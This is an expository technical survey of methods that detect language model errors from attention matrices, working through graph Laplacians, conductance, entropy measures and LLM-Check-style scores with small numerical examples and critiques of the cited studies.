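# Detecting Language Model Errors from the Graph and Spectral Statistics of Attention

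## Attention matrices, model errors and how a detector is scored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities it computes from all the text so far. Its text usually reads fluently whether or not it is true. Since about 2024, several research groups have tried to detect false or unsupported answers using the network's attention matrices, which are tables of weights that set how much each piece of text draws on the pieces before it. The groups summarize these matrices with statistics from information theory (entropy) and from graph theory and linear algebra (connectivity, eigenvalues). Such a detector needs access to the model's internal numbers, so it cannot be used on models that a company offers only through an online interface.

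### From tokens to attention matrices

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into a probability for every possible next token.

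Information moves between tokens only through attention. Each layer holds several attention heads, which run in parallel with separately trained parameters. From every token's hidden state a head computes three vectors, known as the query, the key and the value. The score between token i and token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the key's length d. A function called softmax then turns the scores in each row into weights:

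$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Softmax divides each term by the total of its row, so the weights in a row sum to 1. The head's output for token i is the sum of the value vectors of tokens 1 to i, each multiplied by its weight. The layer uses this output to update the token's hidden state.

The sum in the denominator stops at i because of the causal mask. During training the model has to predict each token from the ones before it, and a later token would give the answer away. The mask therefore sets every score for a later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. All entries above the diagonal vanish, and the matrix is lower triangular. Suppose a text has three tokens, with scores of 1 and 0 in the second row and of 2, 0 and 1 in the third:

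| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The first token can attend only to itself, so row 1 always puts all its weight on that token. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that is still used in this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices for each text. Llama-3.1-8B produces 1,024.

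### Attention sinks

In a real model, the first column often has much more weight than the text would justify. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named this pattern the "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They were trying to save memory in long conversations by discarding the keys and values of old tokens. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) of Llama-2-13B was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Perplexity was still only 5.60 when they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, so the benefit depended on the tokens' position and hardly at all on their meaning.

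They attribute sinks to softmax, which makes each row sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. The surplus weight has to go somewhere, and it goes to the first tokens because almost every later token can attend to them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) adds that the first token's keys and values are unusually short, and that it collects its weight because its key lies at a small angle to the queries. Because its value vector is short, a sink can take most of a row's weight and contribute little to the output. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on one of length 2 adds 0.4.

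*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention sinks protect the model from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the tokens' representations too alike. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) makes a similar argument but calls the evidence unsettled. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work in which the sink carries structured, global information that shapes the output. The error detector in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) relied mostly on sinks with long value vectors, which are the sinks that change the output.

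Attention sinks, such as the start of a text, can distort averages of attention weights. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention changes with distance between tokens. It fell steeply up to a distance of 40 to 50 tokens and then levelled off. At a distance of exactly 100, their sampling happened to hit the start of the text, where the average for Llama-3.2-1B jumped to about 3.7 times its value at distance 5, so they had to exclude that point.

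### What counts as an error, and who decides

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for very different failures. A model answering from memory, with no reference text, may name the wrong capital. A model given a passage in its prompt may assert something the passage does not support, which counts as a hallucination even if it is true. A model working through a calculation or proof may write a step that does not follow, and sometimes still reach the right answer.

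The 2026 study by Binkowski and colleagues covers trivia questions, reading comprehension and school mathematics, and uses the same label for errors in all three. On the mathematics problems, the label depends on whether the answer matches a reference answer, so a solution with an invalid step can be labelled correct if it ends in the right number.

There are four usual ways to assign labels:

- Exact match compares the answer with a reference string. It is cheap and repeatable, but marks "JFK" wrong if the reference is "John F. Kennedy".
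- A judging model reads the question, the reference and the answer. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, used gpt-4o-mini, with a third verdict for answers, such as refusals, whose correctness was unclear. Any systematic mistake of the judge becomes part of what the detector learns.
- A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, leaves no room for opinion about validity. It applies only to mathematics in a formal language.
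- Human raters can handle nearly anything, slowly. MedHallu, a benchmark of medical answers, has an expert-labelled subset of 1,000.

It also matters whether the model wrote the answer itself. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues let each model answer the questions. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, used forced scoring, running the model over right and wrong answers supplied with the benchmark instead of having it generate any. Both studies report results on a question set called HaluEval, but the results measure different things, because the wrong answers were the model's own in the first study and someone else's in the second.

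### Scoring a detector

For a statistic that gives one number per answer, Cohen's d is the average for errors minus the average for correct answers, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If errors average 0.30, correct answers average 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.10, then d is −1. The sign of d gives the statistic's polarity, so the negative value here means that low values indicate error.

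AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose two errors score 0.9 and 0.6, and three correct answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The first error scores higher than all three correct answers and the second scores higher than two, so the error scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a Cohen's d of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d of 0.3 to only 0.58.

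A probe is a small classifier that takes internal quantities of the model as input, and in this literature it is nearly always logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total z to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With a single input x, a weight of −10 and a constant of 3, an answer with x = 0.2 has z = 1 and an error probability of 0.73, while one with x = 0.5 has z = −2 and an error probability of 0.12. The researcher fits the weights on labelled answers and should report the AUROC on answers not used in the fitting.

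A training-free score applies a fixed formula without any fitting, and it can do much worse than a trained probe. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues tested an existing score, which combines the logarithms of each token's attention to itself, on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Summed over all heads, the score reached an AUROC of 0.532, barely above chance. A probe given the same quantity separately for each head reached 0.842. A plausible reason is that high values indicate errors in some heads and correct answers in others, so the differences cancel in a plain sum but a probe can weight each head separately. However, the probe also had the advantage of training on labelled answers to the same kind of question.

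A detector described as "training-free" may still need labels. Dahlem and colleagues compute their statistics without labels, but they report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, which amounts to choosing the sign of the score after looking at the labels. They acknowledge this and estimate that a working detector would need 50 to 100 labelled examples to fix its sign and threshold.

### Why error might show in attention

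One hypothesis is that errors can come from a bottleneck in the attention graph. If the graph nearly splits into separate parts, little information passes between those parts of the text, and the answer suffers. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues proposed this in 2025 and tested, for each head, whether eigenvalues from the attention graph differed between right and wrong answers to TriviaQA. In Llama-3.1-8B, the eigenvalues differed significantly in 91% of heads. This is encouraging for detection but only weakly supports the bottleneck hypothesis, because the two-sided test would have detected a difference in either direction.

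Attention might also spread too thinly. A head that gives every earlier token about the same weight returns roughly their average, in which the one relevant token hardly counts. Dahlem and colleagues estimate conductance, which is low when a graph has a bottleneck and high when attention is spread this way, and report both patterns among wrong answers. On HaluEval, 47.5% of wrong answers on average fell in the lowest third of conductance values; on MedHallu, 45.1% fell in the highest third. For Pythia-160M, a very small model, Cohen's d was −2.6 on HaluEval and +0.3 on MedHallu. The MedHallu shift is slight, and length may account for much of the HaluEval one, because wrong answers there differ sharply in length from right ones. Average attention entropy, the obvious measure of spread, had a d of only 0.04 on HaluEval.

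The remaining hypothesis is that the model fails to use the context, so its answer relies on its own earlier words and too little on the passage in the prompt. This hypothesis suits unsupported claims but is less useful when there is no passage. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz point out, however, that the heaviest sink nearly always lies in the prompt, so a head can place most of its weight there while using almost none of the passage's content.

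All three hypotheses concern the routing of information, and some errors should involve no routing fault at all. If the model never learned a fact, its heads may gather everything relevant in the ordinary way and the answer will still be wrong. Dahlem and colleagues read their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in this light: every method they tried scored between 0.50 and 0.57. They concede that the answers are short, with a median of 10 tokens, and that short texts may simply give these statistics too little to work with. (HaluEval's answers are shorter still, at 7, and did produce a signal, though a heavily confounded one.)

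A better reason to doubt that reading is that a model that repeats a misconception has learned the misconception, so TruthfulQA is a poor stand-in for missing knowledge. Another is that a trained probe in the 2025 study reached 0.829 on the same questions with Llama-3.1-8B's own answers, though without controlling for length. On this evidence, nobody has properly tested the idea that pure ignorance leaves no trace, though the idea is sensible.

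### Predicting an error without explaining it

Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output since Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reported that the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace also showed that they could move the weight in a negative film review from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to changing the weights in this way, because they are trained together with the rest of the model and altering them separately produces a model that training would not. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models towards different attention patterns, the resulting patterns were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's and mostly worse than the originals at guiding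 a simpler classifier. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only one. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, concluded that the question was still open and that the answer depends on the task. Both 2019 papers studied recurrent networks, an older design, so neither settles the question for transformers.

A detector needs a statistic that correlates with error, even if what it measures doesn't cause the error. For example, an obscure question might scatter the attention and separately make a wrong answer likely. The scatter would then predict the error, but reducing the scatter would not correct the answer. Dangal and Shakya tried a similar intervention, raising the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24% in the expectation that the models would use context better. They found no benefit in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, and mixed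 results in OPT-1.3B with a net effect near zero. These results are suggestive at best, because Dangal and Shakya used small models, ran some experiments with only two random seeds, and confirmed the increase in attention only at short distances.

The attention matrix also omits the value vectors, which account for much of what a head does. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. Where most of the failures occurred, the word's mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it didn't.

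## Turning an attention matrix into a graph or an operator

An attention matrix becomes a graph only after several choices, and published detectors make them differently. They differ on whether to keep the heads separate, whether to keep the direction of attention, and how to allow for tokens that attract a great deal of it. Two detectors can therefore both measure "connectivity" and mean different quantities. One small causal matrix is enough to compare them:

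$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Token 3, for example, puts 0.7 of its attention on token 1, 0.1 on token 2 and 0.2 on itself. Token 1 receives 2.3 of the 3 units of attention in the matrix, which makes it a small attention sink.

### One graph per head, or an average

Binkowski and colleagues keep a separate graph for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads and take up to 100 eigenvalues from each graph. This produces so many numbers that they have to compress them before training a probe. Dahlem and colleagues also treat each head separately, but then summarize the results over all heads and layers, for example by their standard deviation. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026), which looks for differences in attention between valid and invalid mathematical proofs, averages the heads of each layer into a single graph.

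Averaging can produce a pattern that no head has. Suppose the third row is (0.8, 0, 0.2) in one head and (0, 0.8, 0.2) in another, while the other rows are as in A. The average is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which splits attention evenly between the two earlier tokens, although each head gives one of them no weight. The Fiedler value, a measure of connectivity explained below, is 0.34 for each head and 0.60 for the average. The Fiedler value of an averaged graph is never lower than the mean of the heads' values. Averaging can therefore hide a bottleneck that exists in some heads, which is a problem if bottlenecks cause errors.

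Noël compared ways of combining heads on Llama-3.1-8B. The largest absolute Cohen's d between valid and invalid proofs was 2.91 with a uniform average, 3.00 with heads weighted by "attention mass", and 2.54 with a single head. Averaging did better than using a single head, but the comparison didn't include keeping all the heads separate.

The first two figures differ, but they should be the same. A head's attention mass is the sum of all the entries in its matrix. Every row sums to 1, so for a text of N tokens every head has a mass of exactly N, and mass weighting is identical to the uniform average. Noël notes that the masses are equal, but still describes mass weighting as marginally better. Something else must have differed between the two runs. Until someone identifies it, a gap of about 0.1 in these comparisons is not a reason to prefer one construction to another.

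### Directed or symmetrised

Read directly, A is a directed graph with an edge of weight A_ij from token i to each token j that it attends to. Most of the theory of graph spectra, however, concerns undirected graphs, whose matrices are symmetric. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A symmetric matrix always has real eigenvalues and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and a directed graph's matrix may have neither. Noël therefore averages the matrix with its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged:

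$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + A^\top) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.3 & 0.35 \\ 0.3 & 0.4 & 0.05 \\ 0.35 & 0.05 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The link between tokens 2 and 3 now has a weight of 0.05 in both directions. For a causal matrix, this doesn't lose any information about which token attended to which. Attention only runs from later tokens to earlier ones, so doubling the entries below the diagonal and deleting those above it recovers A exactly. Replacing the matrix with its eigenvalues does lose this information, because the eigenvalues stay the same if the tokens are renumbered.

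If A is not symmetrised, its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, 1, 0.4 and 0.2, because A is triangular. These entries are each token's attention to itself, so the eigenvalues do not depend on how a token divides the rest of its attention among the earlier tokens.

For the symmetrised graph, the usual object is the Laplacian, the degree matrix minus the weight matrix. A token's weight on itself appears in both and cancels:

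$$L = D - W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & -0.3 & -0.35 \\ -0.3 & 0.35 & -0.05 \\ -0.35 & -0.05 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues solve λ(λ² − 1.4λ + 0.4125) = 0, which gives 0, about 0.42 and about 0.98. If each token i is assigned a number x_i, then xᵀLx is the sum of W_ij(x_i − x_j)² over all pairs of tokens. This sum is zero when every token has the same number, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second-smallest, the Fiedler value, is the least the sum can be when the numbers add up to zero and their squares add up to 1. It is low when the graph nearly splits into separate parts, because giving each part its own number then adds little to the sum. Here the eigenvector for 0.42 is proportional to (0.09, −1.09, 1), so tokens 2 and 3, which have the weakest link, get the lowest and highest numbers.

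The eigenvalues of A are each token's attention to itself, while those of L describe how strongly the links between tokens connect the graph. Either set can change while the other stays the same. Changing the third row of A to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) leaves the eigenvalues of A at 1, 0.4 and 0.2 but changes those of L to 0, 0.60 and 0.80. Changing the second and third rows to (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) instead changes the eigenvalues of A to 1, 0.3 and 0.3 but leaves those of L at 0, 0.42 and 0.98.

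### Which Laplacian

L is known as the combinatorial Laplacian, and tokens with high degree have a large influence on it. If each of 499 later tokens puts 0.8 of its attention on the first one, the largest eigenvalue is at least 200, whatever the rest of the text is doing. Two other versions divide by the degrees:

$$L_{\text{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad L_{\text{rw}} = I - D^{-1} W$$

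These are the symmetric-normalised and the random-walk Laplacians. Their eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2, so a sink can't inflate them without limit. The drawback is that they no longer reflect the absolute amount of attention, so doubling every weight in the graph has no effect. Normalising also makes the eigenvalues depend on self-attention again, because a token's weight on itself is part of its degree. In the example the degrees are 1.65, 0.75 and 0.6, and both Laplacians have the eigenvalues 0, 0.60 and 0.93. The two have the same eigenvalues in every graph, because one is a rescaling of the other that changes only the eigenvectors.

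The eigenvectors matter for statistics that combine the graph with the tokens' hidden states. Under L, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 has equal entries, so identical hidden states lie entirely on it. Under L_sym, its entries are proportional to the square roots of the degrees, so identical hidden states would have only 95% of their energy on it in the example, and less in a text with a strong sink. *Catching Contamination Before Generation* (Noël, 2025) used L_sym and one number per token, whereas *Geometry of Reason* used L and the complete hidden states. Both papers report a high-frequency energy ratio, the share of energy on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, but their values cannot be compared with each other.

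In the 2026 paper, the choice of Laplacian made little difference to detection. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best d was 3.00 with the combinatorial Laplacian, 2.88 with the symmetric-normalised one and 2.81 with the random-walk one. The last two have identical eigenvalues, so neither the Fiedler value nor any other statistic of the eigenvalues alone can explain the 0.07 difference between them. The difference must involve the eigenvectors or the hidden states, unless it has the same unknown source as the 0.09 gap between two identical ways of averaging heads. Noël revised the labels after seeing which rejected proofs the method had classed as valid, so the absolute size of these figures is hard to interpret. The differences between them are also too small to favour any of the three Laplacians.

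### Attention as a Markov chain

Each row of A sums to 1, so its entries can also serve as the probabilities of a random walk, in which a walker on token i jumps to token j with probability A_ij. This walk is a Markov chain, a process in which the next position depends only on the current one. A walker who starts on token 3 is on token 1 with probability 0.7 after one step, 0.90 after two and 0.96 after three.

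Once the walker reaches token 1, it stays there, because token 1 can attend only to itself. Markov chains are often summarized by the long-run share of time the walker spends at each position, but for a causal matrix this is nearly always 100% on the first token, whatever the text. Binkowski and colleagues use the Markov-chain picture to motivate their interest in bottlenecks, but do not compute these shares.

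Symmetrising lets the random walk return from earlier tokens to later ones. With the transition probabilities D⁻¹W, the long-run share of time it spends at each token is proportional to that token's degree, here 55%, 25% and 20%. These shares do vary from text to text. However, the links from earlier tokens to later ones exist only because of the symmetrising, so the walk describes how strongly the tokens are connected and no longer traces where a token's information came from.

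### Queries and keys as separate nodes

Dahlem and colleagues give each token two nodes, one for its role as a query (the token that attends) and one for its role as a key (the token that receives attention). The entry A_ij is the weight of the link between query i and key j. The graph is bipartite, meaning that every link joins a query node to a key node. Although the links are undirected, the graph keeps the two directions of attention separate, because the link between query 3 and key 2 is distinct from the link between query 2 and key 3.

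They then divide by the square roots of the degrees on both sides:

$$M = D_Q^{-1/2} A\, D_K^{-1/2} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.66 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.40 & 0.57 & 0 \\ 0.46 & 0.14 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

D_Q holds the row sums, which are all 1, so it has no effect. D_K holds the column sums 2.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The normalization shrinks the columns of tokens that receive a lot of attention and enlarges those of tokens that receive little.

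The singular values of M, the square roots of the eigenvalues of MMᵀ, are 1, 0.46 and 0.36 in this example. The first is always 1. If σ₂ is the second, then 1 − σ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the bipartite graph's symmetric-normalised Laplacian, the counterpart of the token graph's Fiedler value. A σ₂ close to 1 therefore indicates a bottleneck.

Conductance measures a bottleneck more directly. For a set S of nodes,

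$$\phi(S) = \frac{\text{weight of the links leaving } S}{\min(\text{total degree in } S,\ \text{total degree outside } S)}$$

and the conductance φ of the graph is the lowest value over all possible sets. The weakest cut in the example separates query 2 and key 2 from the rest. Links with weights of 0.6 and 0.1 cross it, and the two nodes have a total degree of 1.5, so φ = 0.7/1.5 ≈ 0.47. For a long text, checking every set is hopeless, because the number of sets doubles with each added node. Dahlem and colleagues instead put the nodes in an order derived from the second singular vectors, and check only the cuts that split this order in two. The result is an estimate, which they found to be within a factor of 2 on randomized matrices but which has no such guarantee in general.

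The Cheeger inequality connects the two measures:

$$\frac{\phi^2}{2} \le 1 - \sigma_2 \le 2\phi$$

In the example, the inequality is 0.11 ≤ 0.54 ≤ 0.93. σ₂ alone puts φ between 0.27 and 1.04, which is not much help because conductance never exceeds 1. The inequality is more useful near a bottleneck. If σ₂ is 0.98, φ must be between 0.01 and 0.2.

Cheeger's inequality also depends on how the Laplacian is normalised. *Geometry of Reason* states it for the combinatorial Laplacian as λ₂/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2λ₂), where h divides the weight of a cut by the number of tokens on its smaller side. The upper bound is wrong in general. For ten nodes with a link of weight 1 between every pair, λ₂ is 10 and h is 5, but √(2λ₂) is only 4.47. A correct upper bound has to grow with the highest degree in the graph, so a strong attention sink makes it very loose.

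To help interpret conductance values, Dahlem and colleagues calculated them for two idealised heads, using cuts that separate the first t tokens from the rest. In the first head, each token attends evenly to itself and everything before it. Each later token i therefore gives a share of t/i to the first t tokens, and the total weight crossing the cut is t·u, where u = 1/(t+1) + … + 1/n. The total degree of the first t tokens is t(2 + u). If they form the smaller side, t is at most n/2, so u is at least 1/2 and the conductance, u/(2 + u), is at least 1/5. A separate argument gives the same minimum for the remaining cuts. In the second head, each token attends only to a window of the latest w tokens. At most w tokens after the cut can attend to tokens before it, so conductance is at most w divided by the smaller of t and n − t. With a window of 50 in a text of 1,000 tokens, the cut in the middle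 has a conductance of at most 50/500 = 0.1.

Real heads differ widely between models. Dahlem and colleagues counted how often a head had a cut of this kind below 1/5. They found one 18–19% of the time in GPT-2, 45–63% in Pythia-160M and 80–82% in Flan-T5's decoder, the network that writes its output after a separate network reads the input. They used at most 50 texts per dataset, but the gaps are wide. A conductance that is unusually low for one model may therefore be ordinary for another, whether or not the answer is right.

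The bipartite graph can also disagree with the token graph about which of two texts is better connected. The table shows what happens to the example when token 3 divides its attention evenly between tokens 1 and 2:

| | Third row (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | Third row (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of A | 1, 0.40, 0.20 | 1, 0.40, 0.20 |
| Eigenvalues of L | 0, 0.42, 0.98 | 0, 0.60, 0.80 |
| Eigenvalues of L_sym and L_rw | 0, 0.60, 0.93 | 0, 0.67, 0.89 |
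| Singular values of M | 1, 0.46, 0.36 | 1, 0.54, 0.26 |
| Conductance of the query–key graph | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The Fiedler value rises from 0.42 to 0.60 because the change strengthens the weak link between tokens 2 and 3. Conductance falls from 0.47 to 0.33 because the change also weakens the links from queries 2 and 3 to key 1, the hub of the bipartite graph. If the second matrix came from a wrong answer, the error would coincide with higher connectivity in a detector based on the Fiedler value and lower connectivity in one based on conductance.

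### Statistics that cannot see direction

Transposing M swaps queries and keys, so attention from token 3 to token 1 becomes attention from token 1 to token 3. Dahlem and colleagues prove that two families of statistics are the same for M and Mᵀ, so they can't be used to determine which way information flows.

One family consists of functions of the eigenvalues of the symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2. Here the proof is immediate, as transposing M leaves this sum as it was. The other consists of functions of the singular values, including σ₂. For these, Dahlem and colleagues form the matrix of the bipartite graph:

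$$H(M) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & M \\ M^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of H(M) are the singular values of M, each with a plus and a minus sign. Listing the keys before the queries turns H(M) into H(Mᵀ). This only renumbers the nodes, which doesn't change the eigenvalues, so M and Mᵀ have the same singular values, and any function of the singular values gives the same result for both.

To measure what the symmetric part leaves out, they define the asymmetry coefficient

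$$G(M) = \frac{\lVert M_{\text{asym}} \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F + \varepsilon}, \qquad M_{\text{asym}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^\top)$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. G is 0 for a symmetric matrix. For the example it is 0.38. Transposing M only reverses the sign of M_asym, so G doesn't change either. It measures how much asymmetry there is and is itself blind to direction, as Dahlem and colleagues point out. They suggest that a statistic with a sign, such as the match between M − Mᵀ and a fixed template, could recover the direction.

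In a causal model such as GPT-2 or Llama, G measures how much the tokens attend to one another instead of to themselves, after the adjustment for popular tokens. Every entry above the diagonal is zero, so with ε = 0 the square of G is half the share of the squared weight that lies off the diagonal. In the example that share is 0.29, so G is the square root of 0.145, or 0.38. G can't exceed 1/√2, about 0.71, and it reaches 0 only if each token attends only to itself.

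The theorem is correct, but it matters less for causal models, which never produce the transposed matrix, in which earlier tokens would attend to later ones. Dahlem and colleagues also prove that the statistics unaffected by transposing together identify M up to a transposition, and the causal mask determines which of the two matrices is M. A detector for a causal model loses information mainly by reducing a large matrix to a few numbers. In models such as BERT, where tokens attend both forwards and backwards, these statistics do lose information about direction.

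### Does the theorem cover LapEigvals?

Dahlem and colleagues include LapEigvals, the detector of Binkowski and colleagues, among the blind methods. They describe it as taking eigenvalues from the Laplacian of a symmetrised graph. The published formula contains no symmetrising. It subtracts the attention matrix itself from a diagonal matrix of degrees,

$$L = D - A, \qquad d_{ii} = \frac{\sum_u a_{ui}}{\text{number of nonzero } a_{ui}}$$

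so that the degree of token i is the average of column i, the mean attention it receives from itself and every later token. This Laplacian is triangular, like A, and its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries d_ii − a_ii.

For the example, the column averages are 2.3/3, 0.5/2 and 0.2, or 0.77, 0.25 and 0.20. Subtracting the diagonal of A gives eigenvalues of −0.23, −0.15 and 0. In the transposed matrix the columns are the old rows, which sum to 1, so the averages are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10 and 0.13. Because transposing changes the eigenvalues, LapEigvals does not belong in the blind class. The eigenvalues also change if the formula is applied to M instead of A. Dahlem and colleagues refer to a derivation in a supplement, but this counterexample rules out the claim for the formula as published. The claim would hold for a version that symmetrised the matrix first.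 It also holds for the older score built from each token's attention to itself, which they list as well, because transposing leaves the diagonal unchanged.

LapEigvals has a different limitation, which affects causal models too. The column average records how much attention a token receives but not which later tokens it comes from. Suppose that in a text of four tokens, tokens 1 and 2 attend only to themselves, and tokens 3 and 4 each keep half of their attention and give the other half away. If token 3 gives its half to token 1 and token 4 gives its half to token 2, the graph has two separate parts, and the Fiedler value of the symmetrised graph is 0. If both divide their halves equally between tokens 1 and 2, the graph is connected and the Fiedler value is 0.25. The column totals and the diagonal are the same in both cases, and so are all four LapEigvals eigenvalues, as long as the average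 counts every position the mask allows (softmax never gives these a weight of exactly zero). The eigenvalues can therefore be the same whether or not the graph is connected. Binkowski and colleagues chose the Laplacian because its eigenvalues can reveal bottlenecks, but that is a property of symmetric Laplacians, and theirs is not symmetric.

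## Attention entropy and the attention a token pays to itself

Some detectors use attention matrices without building a graph. They either treat each row as a probability distribution and measure how widely it is spread, or read only the diagonal, which holds the weight each token puts on itself. Both statistics take little extra computation because the model has already computed the weights.

### Measuring the spread of a row

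The Shannon entropy of a row with weights p₁ to pₙ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \ln p_j$$

Attention entropy is zero when one token receives all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n tokens receive equal weight. For (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the third row of the example matrix, it is 0.25 + 0.23 + 0.32 = 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The maximum for three tokens is ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

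The Rényi entropy of order 2 squares the weights before adding them:

$$H_2(p) = -\ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j^2$$

The order-2 Rényi entropy of the third row is −ln 0.54, or 0.62. Shannon and Rényi entropy can rank rows differently by spread. The second row, (0.6, 0.4), has a Shannon entropy of 0.67 and an order-2 Rényi entropy of 0.65, so the third row is more spread out by Shannon entropy but less spread out by Rényi entropy.

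In long texts, Shannon entropy and order-2 entropy differ mainly because of small weights. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on an attention sink and divides the remaining 0.2 evenly among other tokens. With 1,000 other tokens instead of 10, the Shannon entropy rises from 0.96 to 1.88, while the order-2 entropy rises only from 0.440 to 0.446. Neither entropy depends on which tokens receive the weight, so a head that concentrates on the relevant word has the same entropy as one that concentrates equally on an irrelevant word.

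*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another, to compare each row with uniform attention. This amounts to subtracting the entropy from its maximum:

$$D(p \,\Vert\, \text{uniform}) = \ln n - H(p)$$

The example row has a divergence of 1.10 − 0.80 = 0.30. The method averages the divergence over the generated tokens to get one number per head. At each token, ln n is the same for every head, so the difference between two heads' divergences is the difference between their entropies with the sign reversed. A linear probe on divergences therefore differs from one on entropies only by a term that grows with the length of the text.

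### LLM-Check's attention score

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, began from the determinant of the attention matrix, which equals the product of its eigenvalues. For a causal matrix these are the diagonal entries, so the logarithm of the determinant is

$$\ln \det A = \sum_{j} \ln A_{jj}$$

In the example, the diagonal entries are 1, 0.4 and 0.2, so the sum of their logarithms is 0 − 0.92 − 1.61 = −2.53. The score measures only the attention each token pays to itself, although it is derived from eigenvalues.

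Sriramanan and colleagues divide the sum by the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer, which gives −0.84 here. They then "aggregate" the heads of one layer but don't give a formula. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) writes this step as an average. Within one layer of one model, an average and a sum rank the answers identically.

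The score still depends on text length, even when averaged over tokens. If a head attends evenly to the current token and all earlier ones, token j gives itself an attention weight of 1/j. The average logarithm of these weights falls from −0.60 for a text of three tokens to −3.64 for one of 100.

In their main test, Sriramanan and colleagues ran three models over passages that human annotators had checked for errors. The attention score reached an AUROC of 0.72 with both Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, and 0.68 with Llama-3-8B. INSIDE, which compares several answers to the same prompt, reached 0.59, and the perplexity of the answer reached 0.53.

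There are reasons to discount these figures a little. The reported percentages imply only 167 passages with errors and 167 without, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03. The results also come from a different layer in each model (21, 19 and 23), and the score's performance varied considerably between layers, so choosing the best layer would overstate its performance. The table of results also gives Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B the same AUROC, to a hundredth of a percentage point, on each of the three measures based on output probabilities. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely, so at least one model's baseline figures are probably a copying error.

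The score did worse elsewhere. On news summaries from the RAGTruth benchmark, the score computed from Llama-2-7B's attention had an AUROC of 0.54 for that model's own summaries and 0.58 for those of four other models. On 500 passages, some with errors inserted by GPT-3, its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.77 for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The score also barely beat chance on trivia questions when Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues summed it over all heads.

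### What raises and lowers self-attention

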